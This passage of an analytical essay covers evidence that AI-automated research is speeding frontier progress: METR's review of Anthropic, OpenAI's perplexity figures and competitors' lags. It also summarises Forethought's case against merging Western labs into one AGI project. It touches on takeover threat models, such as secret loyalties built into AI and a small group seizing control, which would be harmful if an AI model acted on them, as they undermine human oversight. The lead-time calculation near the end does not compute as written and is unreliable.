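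Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR itself raised. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement on ordinary work, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR saw no obstacle that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

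Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason implies that rivals could copy at least some of the methods if they knew about them. If so, the speed-up would stay with the leaders only while they kept those methods secret.

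The acceleration is also hard to see in released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at those models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

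OpenAI's evidence also points to acceleration, but less clearly to AI as the cause. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of how well the company's models predict text after pre-training. The scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). The researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. OpenAI credits the improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki still thinks AI-driven research could bring an avalanche of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027.

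None of these sources measures the followers, though the argument for a return depends on them as much as on the leaders. If the leaders had roughly doubled their speed in October 2025 while Chinese developers kept their old pace, a lag of six months should have grown to about nine by October 2026, but the measured lags were still around six or seven months. Perhaps the followers sped up as well, since they can use strong public models in their own research. The acceleration may also be smaller than METR's main estimate, or most of it may be in models that outsiders can't compare. Only the last explanation would revive the few-projects assumption, and public benchmarks can't confirm it.

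The answer affects Anthropic's promises about delay, which apply to models that could plausibly explain a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

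### One Western project or several

If the frontier is concentrating anyway, governments could go further and merge the leading companies into one project, as some governance plans propose. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, examines what would follow.

A merger would end most racing between Western companies. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also restrain this racing, and companies sometimes compete to appear safer. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling compute could lengthen the American lead, leaving more time to pause later. But China might centralise in response, a single project could become bureaucratic, and politicians who had created it to beat China would find it harder to stop at the crucial moment.

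Security involves a similar trade-off, because a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money for defending them, but would also be a more attractive target. Forethought thinks a merger would probably do more to protect model weights from less skilled thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have more reason to try.

Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Several companies compete to sell AI to everyone else, and their experts can expose each other's misconduct. A single project would have no rival and would work closely with the government, which would make it easier for a small group to build secret loyalties into the AI or seize control. Checks and balances could reduce the danger, but a very powerful project might ignore them. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be bad overall.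 It has little confidence in this view, but thinks nobody should be very confident in the opposite one.

Some people object even to a well-run project, because the rest of the world would be at the mercy of any organisation that could dominate everyone else, however kindly it behaved. Power also tends to free people from the social pressures that keep them decent. A few independent projects would reduce these worries, although they might collude.

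Forethought doesn't think centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, a second project can still pay its way. The larger danger is that automated research gives one company an unbeatable advantage. To prevent this, Forethought suggests, among other measures, making the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. By the formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, such a model would be behind the leader's best by about

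0.17 × log 10 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.71 years, or eight and a half months

Recent leads of one company over another have lasted three weeks to three and a half months, so this rule would have no effect today. It would matter only if one company pulled much further ahead. If progress were twice as fast as it is now, the rule would cap the lead at about four months.

The proposal spreads capabilities among a few companies to stop any one company from dominating, while other plans try to stop capabilities from spreading at all. A merged Western project would also leave out Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and could not control the weights they have already published.
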